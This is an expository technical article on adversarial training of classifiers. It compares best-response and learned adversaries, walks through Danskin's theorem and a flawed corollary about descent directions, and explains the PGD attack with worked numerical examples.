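# Best-response adversaries and learned adversaries in adversarial training

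## Adversarial training and its two kinds of adversary

Adversarial training is a machine learning method that trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. An adversary, usually a second piece of software, searches for these inputs, and training adjusts the model to do better on them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it, and have since applied it to other systems, including language models.

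Adversarial training can use two kinds of adversary. A best-response adversary computes a new attack against the current model at every training step and keeps nothing from earlier steps. A learned adversary has its own parameters, which persist from step to step and gradually improve. The choice between them affects what the training procedure minimizes, and whether it minimizes any single function at all.

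### Models, losses and adversarial examples

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol θ denotes together. An image classifier, for instance, takes a picture x and returns a guess at its label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the guess is: close to zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a collection of labelled examples by gradient descent. The gradient ∇θL lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss:

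θ ← θ − η ∇θL(θ, x, y)

Here η is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, whose average gradient estimates the gradient over all the data. The average loss remains the same function of θ throughout training.

Small changes to an input can fool a network even when its average loss is low. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a deep network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they obtained by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and researchers still study them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, deals with pairs of images that look identical to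 a person but receive different labels from a network.

Random changes to an input do far less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. Consider a classifier that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and the total change grows with n. Random shifts mostly cancel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient, and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images after ordinary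 training, but only 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with the attacks continually recomputed against the current model. Training on random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, as two control networks trained that way had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on attacked images.

As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the usual training objective is expected loss on a given distribution of data, and it includes no adversary. These failures are therefore not a malfunction of ordinary training. A designer who wants resistance to an adversary has to include one in the objective.

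### The min-max objective

The first step is to fix what the adversary may do. For each input there is an allowed set S of perturbations δ. For images the most common choice permits a change of at most ε in each pixel, although researchers have also studied limits on the overall length of δ, as well as small rotations and translations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then made the following problem their central object of study:

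min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples (x, y). The inner maximization finds an attack on a given model, and the outer minimization trains a model against the attack. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) had earlier written down the same problem in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, for a finite training set and with a limit on the size of each perturbation.

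The formula is attractive because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the worst loss within S is small, every attack within S fails, whatever its method. The guarantee holds only within S, and it requires the true maximum loss rather than the loss from the best attack an algorithm found.

Let the payoff f(θ, δ) be the loss of the model θ under the attack δ. Over a whole dataset, δ is a collection of perturbations, one per example, and f is the average loss. Training adjusts θ to lower f, and the adversary chooses δ to raise it. The worst-case loss φ(θ) is the largest value of f(θ, δ) over all allowed attacks. Because each example has its own perturbation, the maximum average loss equals the average of the maximum losses, so φ is the function that the min-max problem minimizes. In most of what follows, φ is also the stated loss, meaning the objective the designers write down.

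One property of φ matters more than any other: it is a function of θ alone. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w, offset b and labels y = ±1, makes this concrete. FGSM is exact for this model, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, so the maximization has a closed form:

φ(w, b) = E[ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))) ]

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The adversary has vanished from the formula, leaving only the term ε‖w‖₁ behind. One could minimize this function by ordinary gradient descent without ever constructing an attack. Deep networks allow no such shortcut, and training has to get its attacks from somewhere.

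The worst-case criterion is older than neural networks. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the principle of minimizing the maximum risk in 1939, as one way to choose a decision procedure under uncertainty, according to the entry on him in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (2008). In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he proved theorems about zero-sum two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Robust optimization, which dates from the 1970s and expanded rapidly from the mid-1990s, applies the criterion to planning and engineering problems with uncertain data. Mądry and colleagues place their formula in this tradition.

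An old objection to the worst-case criterion also applies to adversarial training. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, compares a decision that pays 3 in each of ten scenarios with one that pays 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The worst-case rule selects the first because its worst payoff is 3 rather than 0, even though the second pays 450 on average. Whether that is prudent or absurd depends on which scenarios belong in the set. In adversarial training, the corresponding decision is how large to make S, and the choice of adversary does not settle it.

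### Two training procedures

The first procedure takes the inner maximization literally and solves it anew at each step:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y)
    find the δ in S that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y)
    θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)      (holding δ fixed)
    discard δ
```

This is training with a best-response adversary. Huang and colleagues published pseudocode with this structure, with an approximate maximization on the second line of the loop. Approximation is unavoidable for deep networks and is usually done with the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which takes several gradient steps to raise the loss and projects the result back onto the allowed set after each step. It is not obvious that the third line lowers φ, since it holds δ fixed while the worst attack may change with θ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives conditions under which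 it does.

The second procedure gives the adversary parameters w. Write δ_w(x, y) for the perturbation that an adversary with those parameters produces:

```
choose starting values for θ and w
repeat:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y)
    θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x + δ_w(x, y), y)
    w ← w + σ ∇w L(θ, x + δ_w(x, y), y)
    keep w for the next step
```

Here σ is the adversary's step size. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, studied an adversary of this type, a neural network that turns a clean image into a perturbed one. The training rules they tried included these alternating steps of descent and ascent, which they took from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a network that produces artificial samples trains against another that tries to tell them from real ones. Once trained, the attack network can perturb a new image in a single pass, which is faster than solving an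 optimization problem for each image, as a best-response adversary must.

An adversary state is whatever an adversary carries from one update of the model to the next. In the second procedure the state is w, and the first procedure has none. An adversary that stores its latest perturbations and improves them at the next opportunity also has state, even though that state is not the weights of a network.

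Adversarial training's resemblance to GANs often causes confusion. In their 2018 lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues warn against equating the recompute-and-update procedure with GANs, and instead compare it to data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the data. The comparison fits in one respect, since after the attack step the model takes an ordinary training step on the modified inputs.

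### Order of play

Both procedures appear to attempt the same min-max problem, in which the model commits to θ and the adversary then responds with full knowledge of θ. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same formalism. In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that adversarial training in its standard formulation is sequential, and that much earlier analysis took its definition of a solution from simultaneous games.

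Going second never hurts. For any particular model θ′ and attack δ′,

min over θ of f(θ, δ′) ≤ f(θ′, δ′) ≤ max over δ of f(θ′, δ).

The left side depends only on δ′ and the right side only on θ′, and the inequality holds for every pair. Choosing the δ′ that makes the left side largest and the θ′ that makes the right side smallest gives

max over δ of min over θ of f ≤ min over θ of max over δ of f.

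The model's loss is therefore at least as high when it moves first as when it moves second, and it can be strictly higher even in a two-by-two game. The table below adapts an example from Sniedovich, turning each payoff p into a loss of 5 − p.

| Loss | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the model goes first, the best choice is Model 1, which has a loss of 3 when the adversary responds with Attack A. If the adversary goes first, its best choice is Attack B, because the best response to Attack B is Model 1, with a loss of 2, while the best response to Attack A is Model 2, with a loss of 1.

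A minimax point is a choice of model parameters that minimizes φ, which makes it the best choice for a player whose opponent replies after seeing it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Model 1 is the minimax choice, but it does not form a Nash equilibrium with Attack A, because switching models would lower the loss if the attack stayed at A. None of the other three pairs is an equilibrium either. If both players could randomize, there would be one, with an average loss of 2.5, but an ordinary training run ends with a single set of parameters. Wald's criterion does not require an equilibrium, because the decision maker moves once and the worst case follows.

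Continuous games can behave in the same way. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), which has no Nash equilibrium in single choices, not even a local one. Whoever moves second can set x + y to any value, so the payoff is 1 when the maximizer moves second and −1 when the minimizer does. A minimax point, by contrast, exists whenever f is continuous and both sets of choices are closed and bounded. The two orders of play are guaranteed to give the same value only under special conditions, chiefly that f is convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's, and the loss of a deep network generally satisfies neither.

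An experiment by Hamm and Mehra illustrates what can go wrong when a model is trained against an existing attack. They generated FGSM attacks on an MNIST classifier, retrained the classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, attacked the retrained classifier, and continued for 80 rounds. With the largest pixel change set at 0.3, the first retrained classifier misclassified 1.5% of the images from the attack it had trained on and 89.2% of those from a fresh attack. By round 80, the classifier's error rate was only 4.3% on a fresh attack but 35.2% on the attack from the first round. FGSM only roughly approximates a worst-case attack, so these figures do not measure φ, but they do illustrate that lowering f against one particular δ is a different task from lowering φ.

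The best-response adversary preserves the order of play, in which the model commits first, at least when its maximization succeeds, because it always responds to the current θ. The learned adversary responds only partially, taking one small step from the current w. The alternating rule treats the two players the same except for the sign and size of their steps, so it doesn't specify that the model commits first.

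### A toy game and three questions

A game in which each player picks one number can show the difference between the two kinds of adversary. The model picks a real number x to lower the payoff xy, and the adversary picks y from −1 to 1 to raise it. The adversary's best response is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. At x = 0, every y gives the same payoff. The worst-case loss is therefore φ(x) = |x|, which has its minimum at x = 0.

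The value of this game is zero regardless of who plays first. Its only Nash equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, so both notions of a solution give the same x. The game is therefore a convenient test, because any difference in how the two adversaries behave must come from the training procedure rather than from a difference in the target.

The slope of xy with respect to x is y, so the model's update is x ← x − ηy. Suppose x = 0.5 and η = 0.1. At this x, a best-response adversary always plays y = 1, so the model moves to 0.4. A learned adversary plays whatever y it has reached so far. If y is 1, the model again moves to 0.4. If y is 0, the model stays at 0.5. If y is still −1 from when x was negative, the model moves to 0.6, away from the minimum.

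Three questions bring out what is at stake, and one can put them to any method of adversarial training:

1. Does the model's expected update depend on its current parameters alone?
2. Is that update the gradient, or a subgradient, of one function?
3. Is that function the stated loss?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the model descends a fixed objective, a single function of θ that does not change during training. That objective is the one the designers intended if the third answer is also yes.

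"Expected" in the first question means averaged over the sampled data. Without the averaging, even ordinary training would fail the test, because two batches drawn at the same θ give different gradients. The test also counts only the adversary's memory, not the optimizer's momentum, because many optimizers blend past gradients into the current step even when the loss is fixed. In the toy game, the best-response adversary passes this first test, but the learned adversary fails it because its y depends on the history of the run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws a parallel distinction for agents that learn from rewards. Treating the other agents as part of a fixed environment is correct only while they are frozen.

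The second question is separate because an update can depend only on the current parameters without descending any function. For example, if a two-parameter model's update always points at a right angle to the line from the origin, the parameters travel in a circle. If each step decreased some function, that function would have a lower value after a full lap, even though the parameters had returned to the same point, which is impossible. Jin and colleagues note that simple descent-ascent updates need not be the gradient of any function and may settle into a cycle for that reason. In the toy game, with equal step sizes and y strictly between its limits, the pair (x, y) moves in the direction (−y, x), which is such a rotation. Counting the adversary's y as part of the current state would therefore make the update depend only on that state, but the update would still not descend any function.

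The word "subgradient" is needed because |x| has a corner at zero, where it has no slope. Any line through the corner with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or below the graph, and each of those slopes is a subgradient. These slopes are also exactly the values of y that a best-response adversary may play at x = 0. With that adversary, the model's update is a subgradient of |x| everywhere, so the answer to all three questions is yes.

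A fixed objective may still be the wrong one. If the adversary always plays y = 1, the update trivially depends on x alone and is the gradient of a single function, x itself. Descending that function sends x toward minus infinity, and once x passes zero, every further step raises the worst-case loss |x|.

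## Danskin's theorem and descent on the worst-case loss

Training against a best-response adversary freezes the attack δ while the model takes its step, so the gradient that the model follows could miss part of the change in φ. When the worst attack δ*(θ) varies smoothly with θ, the chain rule splits the slope of φ into two parts, both evaluated at δ*:

dφ/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂δ)(dδ*/dθ)

The training step uses only ∂f/∂θ. It omits the response term, which is the part of the total gradient that comes from the attack changing with θ.

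At an exact maximum, the response term is zero. Suppose θ and δ are single numbers and f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with limits on δ too wide to matter. The worst attack is δ* = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. With δ frozen at δ*, the slope of f with respect to θ is δ*, which also equals θ. The response term is the slope of f with respect to δ, θ − δ*, times the rate at which δ* changes with θ, which is 1. This product is zero because f is at a maximum in δ. If the worst attack lies on the edge of the allowed set and can only move along that edge, the response term is still zero because f is also at a maximum along the edge.

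This calculation assumes that there is one worst attack and that it moves smoothly. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, drops both assumptions.

### The theorem

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, gives the theorem under these conditions:

- The set S of allowed attacks is compact, which for perturbations of an image means closed and bounded.
- The payoff f(θ, δ) is continuous, and it is differentiable in θ for every δ in S.
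- The gradient ∇θf(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Let S*(θ) be the set of attacks that attain the maximum at θ, and let φ′(θ; h) be the rate at which φ changes as the parameters start to move from θ in the direction h. Then this rate exists for every h, and

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇θf(θ, δ).

In words, when several attacks tie for worst, φ changes at the rate of whichever one gets worse fastest.

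If there is only one worst attack δ*, the maximum has a single candidate and φ′(θ; h) = h · ∇θf(θ, δ*) in every direction. That is what it means for φ to be differentiable with gradient

∇φ(θ) = ∇θf(θ, δ*).

So wherever the worst attack is unique, the gradient computed with that attack held fixed is the gradient of the worst-case loss φ, and training against an exact adversary is ordinary gradient descent on φ.

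The proof bounds the slope of φ from below and above. If δ is a worst-case attack at θ and the parameters move a small distance t in the direction h, the new worst-case loss is at least f(θ + th, δ), because δ is still available to the adversary. The old worst-case loss was exactly f(θ, δ), so φ rises at least as fast as f does with δ held fixed. This holds for every attack that ties for worst at θ.

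For the other bound, let δ_t be a worst attack at the new point θ + th. At the old point it achieved at most φ(θ), so

φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) ≤ f(θ + th, δ_t) − f(θ, δ_t).

The right side equals t times the slope of f under δ_t somewhere between the two points. Because S is compact, some sequence of the attacks δ_t converges to an attack in S as t shrinks to zero. That limit is a worst attack at θ because f is continuous, and the slopes converge too because the gradient of f is continuous. So φ rises no faster than f does under one of the tied attacks.

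*Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states Danskin's theorem without assuming compactness. It instead assumes the two consequences of compactness that the argument needs, namely that the maximizers converge along a subsequence and that the gradients converge with them. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) avoids subsequences and proves a version with approximate maximizers.

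The set of allowed perturbations is usually compact, as Danskin's theorem requires, but many deep networks violate its assumption of a continuous gradient. They use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the gradient jumps at the kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a generalization of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an exactly optimal attack.

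The response term cancels only in the first derivative. In the example f = θδ − δ²/2, the second derivative of f in θ is 0 when δ is frozen, but φ = θ²/2 has a second derivative of 1. Freezing the attack can therefore understate the curvature of φ. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, during the adversarial training of neural networks. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η; in adversarial training it rose and then drifted down to well below that level. Following common practice, they froze the adversarial examples when they computed sharpness, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. Their result need not mean that φ itself is unusually flat.

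### The toy game with an exact adversary

In the toy game with payoff xy and worst-case loss φ(x) = |x|, suppose the model starts at x = 1 with step size 0.1. While x is positive, the best response is unique, so each update is a true gradient step on φ. The model moves to 0.9, then 0.8, and reaches the minimum at 0 after ten steps.

At x = 0, every y is a best response. If the adversary returns y = 0, the model does not move. If it returns y = 1, the model moves to x = −0.1 and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. At x = −0.1, the only best response is y = −1, which moves the model back to 0. If the adversary always returns y = 1 at x = 0, the model alternates between 0 and −0.1 until training ends.

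A model that starts at 0.95 never meets a tie, but it doesn't settle at the minimum either. It descends to 0.05 and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. Once |x| is at most the step size, it stays within that bound, so a model with a step of 0.01 ends within 0.01 of the minimum. If the steps shrink toward zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, the model converges to the minimum.

### Corollary A.2 and its error

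Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem. Their Corollary A.2 states that for any attack δ̄ that attains the maximum, even if others tie with it, −∇θf(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ if it is not zero, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. If this were true, the adversary could return whichever of the tied attacks it found first.

The toy game, which Cevher also uses as a counterexample, contradicts the corollary. At x = 0 the attack y = 1 is a maximizer and its gradient is 1, so by the corollary a move to the left should lower |x|. But |x| is already at its minimum, so a move to the left raises it.

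The mistake is in the last line of the proof. Write g for the gradient at the chosen attack. Applying the theorem in the direction +g gives

φ′(θ; g) = max over δ in S*(θ) of g · ∇θf(θ, δ) ≥ g · g = ‖g‖² > 0,

since δ̄ is one of the candidates in the maximum. This is correct, and it shows that φ rises along +g. Mądry and colleagues then conclude that φ falls along −g. For a differentiable function that would follow, because slopes in opposite directions are negatives of each other. At a corner they need not be: |x| has slope +1 both to the left and to the right of zero. Applying the theorem in the direction the model actually takes gives

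φ′(θ; −g) = max over δ in S*(θ) of −g · ∇θf(θ, δ) ≥ −‖g‖².

The inequality limits how fast φ can fall along −g, but it does not guarantee that φ falls. If the loss under another tied attack increases along −g, φ increases too.

The argument would have worked for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), on adversarial inputs and poisoned models, applies Danskin's theorem to the smallest loss over a set of inputs. The formula then has a minimum instead of a maximum, so the slope along −g is at most −‖g‖². This is because lowering any number tied for smallest lowers the minimum, while lowering the maximum requires lowering every number tied for largest.

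The claim spread before anyone corrected it in print. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes a way of generating adversarial examples, repeats it and cites Danskin's theorem as the reason. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) then published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They showed that a descent step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

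At x = 0 in the toy game, no step can reduce the worst-case loss, so the game may be too easy a counterexample. An example with two parameters leaves room for improvement. Suppose attacks A and B tie for worst, the loss under A has gradient (1, 0), and the loss under B has gradient (−2, 1). The table lists the rate at which each loss changes for several possible steps.

| Step taken | Direction | Loss under A | Loss under B | φ |
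|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the gradient for A | (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Against the gradient for B | (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Against the average of the two | (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Against (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Whether the adversary returns A or B, the model moves in a direction that raises φ at rate 2. Reducing the learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't turn it into a decrease. Averaging the two gradients also fails to lower φ. The direction in the last row, however, lowers both losses.

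### Descending against several attacks at once

The vector (0.1, 0.3) is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the two gradients (the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights). Its weights are 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B.

If the shortest vector in the hull, g*, is nonzero, a small step along −g* lowers the loss under every tied attack. Every other vector g in the hull satisfies g · g* ≥ ‖g*‖², because otherwise a small move from g* toward g would give a shorter vector. Each tied loss therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖g*‖², which is 0.1 in the example. Among directions of the same length, −g* lowers φ fastest. If g* is zero, no direction lowers all the tied losses at a first-order rate, as happens at x = 0 in the toy game.

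Latorre and colleagues based their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this correct reading of the theorem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version that runs the PGD attack from M different starting points, producing M attacks on each example in the batch. The algorithm computes the M corresponding gradients of the batch's average loss and finds the weights that make their combination shortest. It then scales this combination to length one and steps in the opposite direction.

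Computation grows roughly in proportion to M, and a handful of attacks can still leave out one that ties for the largest loss. If each of 100 images has two tied attacks, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one attack per image, and all of them give the same largest average loss. A direction that lowers the loss for three of those combinations may raise it for another.

Experimental results for DDi are mixed. Latorre and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that robustness rose more steeply early in training than with the PGD baseline and that training was more stable. In the accepted version of the paper, they claim the early gain only for networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalization (BatchNorm), a layer that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch. For networks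 with both ReLUs and BatchNorm, they report that PGD training still performs better and that current theory cannot explain why.

Latorre Gomez (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describes the method as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. But Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, says in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

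Such results are easy to misread, as a test on text shows. In *Extreme Miscalibration*, a language model trained with DDi to classify film reviews kept 61% accuracy under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, compared with 20% for an ordinarily trained model. Rescaling the model's output scores before the attack to make them less extreme cut the 61% to 23%. The model had become so confident that its scores gave the attack's search little guidance. This overconfidence came from scaling every update to length one, since ordinary training with the same scaling also produced it. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the combined direction is a good one. With five PGD steps per attack instead of three, DDi's accuracy after rescaling was 31%, compared with 25% for PGD training with five steps and the same update scaling. Some of the gain may be real, although accuracy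 varied by several points between runs and DDi used three attacks per example.

### How much ties matter

One defence of ordinary training is that the corollary fails only at exceptional points. Under the theorem's assumptions, φ is locally Lipschitz (its slopes are bounded near any given θ), so it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) explains that wherever φ is differentiable, all the tied maximizers have the same gradient, which equals ∇φ. If two of them had different gradients, φ would have a corner at that θ.

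Many ties are therefore harmless. If software crops an image before the network reads it, all perturbations of the cropped-out pixels tie, and it makes no difference which one the adversary returns. In the toy game, by contrast, x acts like the weight on a pixel, and the perturbations tie only because that weight is currently zero.

Corollary A.2 is therefore true at almost every θ, but a descent direction guarantees a decrease only for small enough steps, and near a corner those steps can be very small. If the loss under attack A in the earlier example is now 0.001 higher than the loss under attack B, the worst attack is unique and (1, 0) is the true gradient of φ. A step of length t against this gradient lowers the loss under A by t and raises the loss under B by 2t, so φ increases once t exceeds 0.0005. With t = 0.1, it rises by 0.199. Near-ties are thus almost as troublesome as exact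 ties, and they are far more likely, since *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports that attacks from different starting points typically end at different perturbations with similar losses.

Training also tends to move the model toward corners. As the model lowers the loss under the worst attack, other attacks come to produce an equal loss, and the minimum of φ is often at a point where several attacks are tied for worst. In the toy game, the minimum is at the only corner.

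A better defence is that training can converge without lowering φ at every step. Suppose first that f is convex in θ, and let θ* be a minimizer of φ. If g is the gradient at any worst attack, then g is a subgradient of φ, and after a step of size η the squared distance to θ* is

‖θ − ηg − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ*)) + η²‖g‖².

For small η the middle term outweighs the last one, so the model gets closer to the minimizer even if φ goes up.

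For example, let the adversary pick two numbers y₁ and y₂ between −1 and 1, with payoff θ₁y₁ + 2θ₂y₂. The worst-case loss is |θ₁| + 2|θ₂|, with its minimum at the origin. At θ = (2, 0), y₂ does not affect the payoff, and an adversary that plays y₂ = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2). A descent step of size 0.1 moves the model to (1.9, −0.2). The worst-case loss rises from 2 to 2.3, but the distance to the minimum falls from 2 to about 1.91.

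Feng and Paudice proved that real training problems can behave this way. They studied adversarial logistic regression, where the closed form for φ gives the exact worst attack without a search, and assumed that some linear classifier is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example. For any constant step size, φ then approaches zero at a rate of 1/t after t steps, up to logarithmic factors. Yet for any attack size and any number of steps T, there is a dataset on which φ is still above a fixed positive level after T steps and rises at infinitely many steps. The results are compatible because the constant in the 1/t rate depends on the data.

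In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step. The two losses differ only by the penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which has a corner wherever a weight is zero. With a constant step size, descent can keep jumping across such a corner, as it does in the toy game, but here the jumps shrink toward zero because the gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero.

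The loss of a deep network is not convex in θ, so the distance argument does not apply directly, but weak convexity often suffices. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. When the gradient of f in θ changes at a bounded rate, with the same bound for all attacks, a single multiple makes f convex for every δ. The pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is weakly convex.

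For functions of this type, Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy proved in 2018 that the stochastic subgradient method converges. They measured progress by the gradient of a smoothed version of φ, whose size falls in proportion to k^(−1/4) after k steps with suitable step sizes. When that gradient is small, θ is close to a point where φ has a subgradient near zero. The proof doesn't require φ to fall at each step, and the method can use any worst-case attack. However, the result guarantees only a nearly stationary point, which may be far from the minimum. Its smoothness condition also excludes ReLU networks.

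The objective therefore stays fixed even when there are ties. As long as f is smooth in θ, an adversary that always finds an exact maximum gives the model a subgradient of the same function φ at every step. Corollary A.2 was wrong about descent, but the model is still trained on the stated loss.

### Making the worst attack unique

Designers can also remove the ties by changing the adversary's problem. Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi did this in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). In place of a hard limit on each perturbation, their adversary pays a price for its size and maximizes

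L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

where γ sets the price. The penalty comes from a limit on the average squared size of the perturbations over the whole dataset, so the adversary may spend more on one example and less on another.

If the loss curves upward in the input by at most ℓ, and γ is larger than ℓ, then the penalized payoff curves downward by at least γ − ℓ in every direction. It is therefore strongly concave and has exactly one maximizer. By Danskin's theorem, the penalized worst-case loss is then differentiable, and its gradient is the frozen gradient. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument, from strong concavity to a unique maximizer to differentiability, in a proof about how many gradient evaluations min-max problems require.

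In the toy game the penalized payoff is xy − (γ/2)y². With γ = 0.5, the best response is y = 2x, cut off at −1 and 1, and at x = 0 the only best response is y = 0. The penalized worst-case loss is x² for |x| up to 0.5 and |x| − 0.25 beyond that, so the penalty smooths out the corner at zero. Starting from 1 with step size 0.1, the model reaches 0.5 after five steps, as before. From there each step multiplies x by 0.8, giving 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. The model approaches zero without crossing it, and the loss falls at every step.

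The penalty achieves this good behaviour by changing the objective. In the toy game both versions have their minimum at x = 0, but in general the penalized loss and φ have different minimizers. A smaller γ would bring the penalized loss closer to φ, but it would also make the penalized loss steeper around its minimum, which calls for smaller steps. For a neural network, a γ below the curvature ℓ also loses the guarantee of a unique maximizer. A large γ keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantee covers only modest attacks, and the required bound on curvature rules out ReLU activations. A model that trains against the exact penalized adversary performs ordinary gradient descent on a fixed objective, the penalized loss. This matches the designers' objective if they adopt the penalized loss as their stated loss, but not if they still want to minimize the worst case over a fixed set S.

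## Projected gradient attacks as a substitute for the worst case

Exact maximization is infeasible for deep networks of useful size. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* that solving the inner maximization perfectly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack only approximates the worst case, and the approximation is better when the attack searches more thoroughly.

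### How the attack works

Suppose the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε. The PGD attack on an image x with label y then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input. The model's parameters θ stay fixed.
3. Add the attack's step size α to each entry of δ where g is positive, and subtract α where g is negative.
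4. Set any entry of δ above ε back to ε, and any entry below −ε back to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return the final δ.

As a formula, each round is

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(g), −ε, ε).

The clipping is the projection, because it gives the closest perturbation in the allowed set. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the attack has already raised a pixel by 7, another step up would bring the increase to 9, and clipping reduces it to 8.

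The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the gradient itself is typically too small near the original image to make efficient progress, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The sign step also raises a linear approximation of the loss the most among all steps that change each pixel by at most α.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case of PGD. It starts at δ = 0 and sets α = ε, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the full ε. In a deep network, unlike in logistic regression, the gradient can change direction as δ changes. PGD can adjust to this because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

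The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. A pixel whose perturbation starts at −ε needs 2ε/α steps of size α to reach ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, which cover 14 of the 16 units between the two limits. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* that adding steps brings little or no further robustness once there are enough to cross the whole range.

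Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. A ten-step attack is now common practice and makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Mądry and colleagues drew a new random start each time an example came up, so they saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

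### A hundred thousand restarts

A gradient search can get stuck at a poor local maximum. To find out how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. This held for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, though the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

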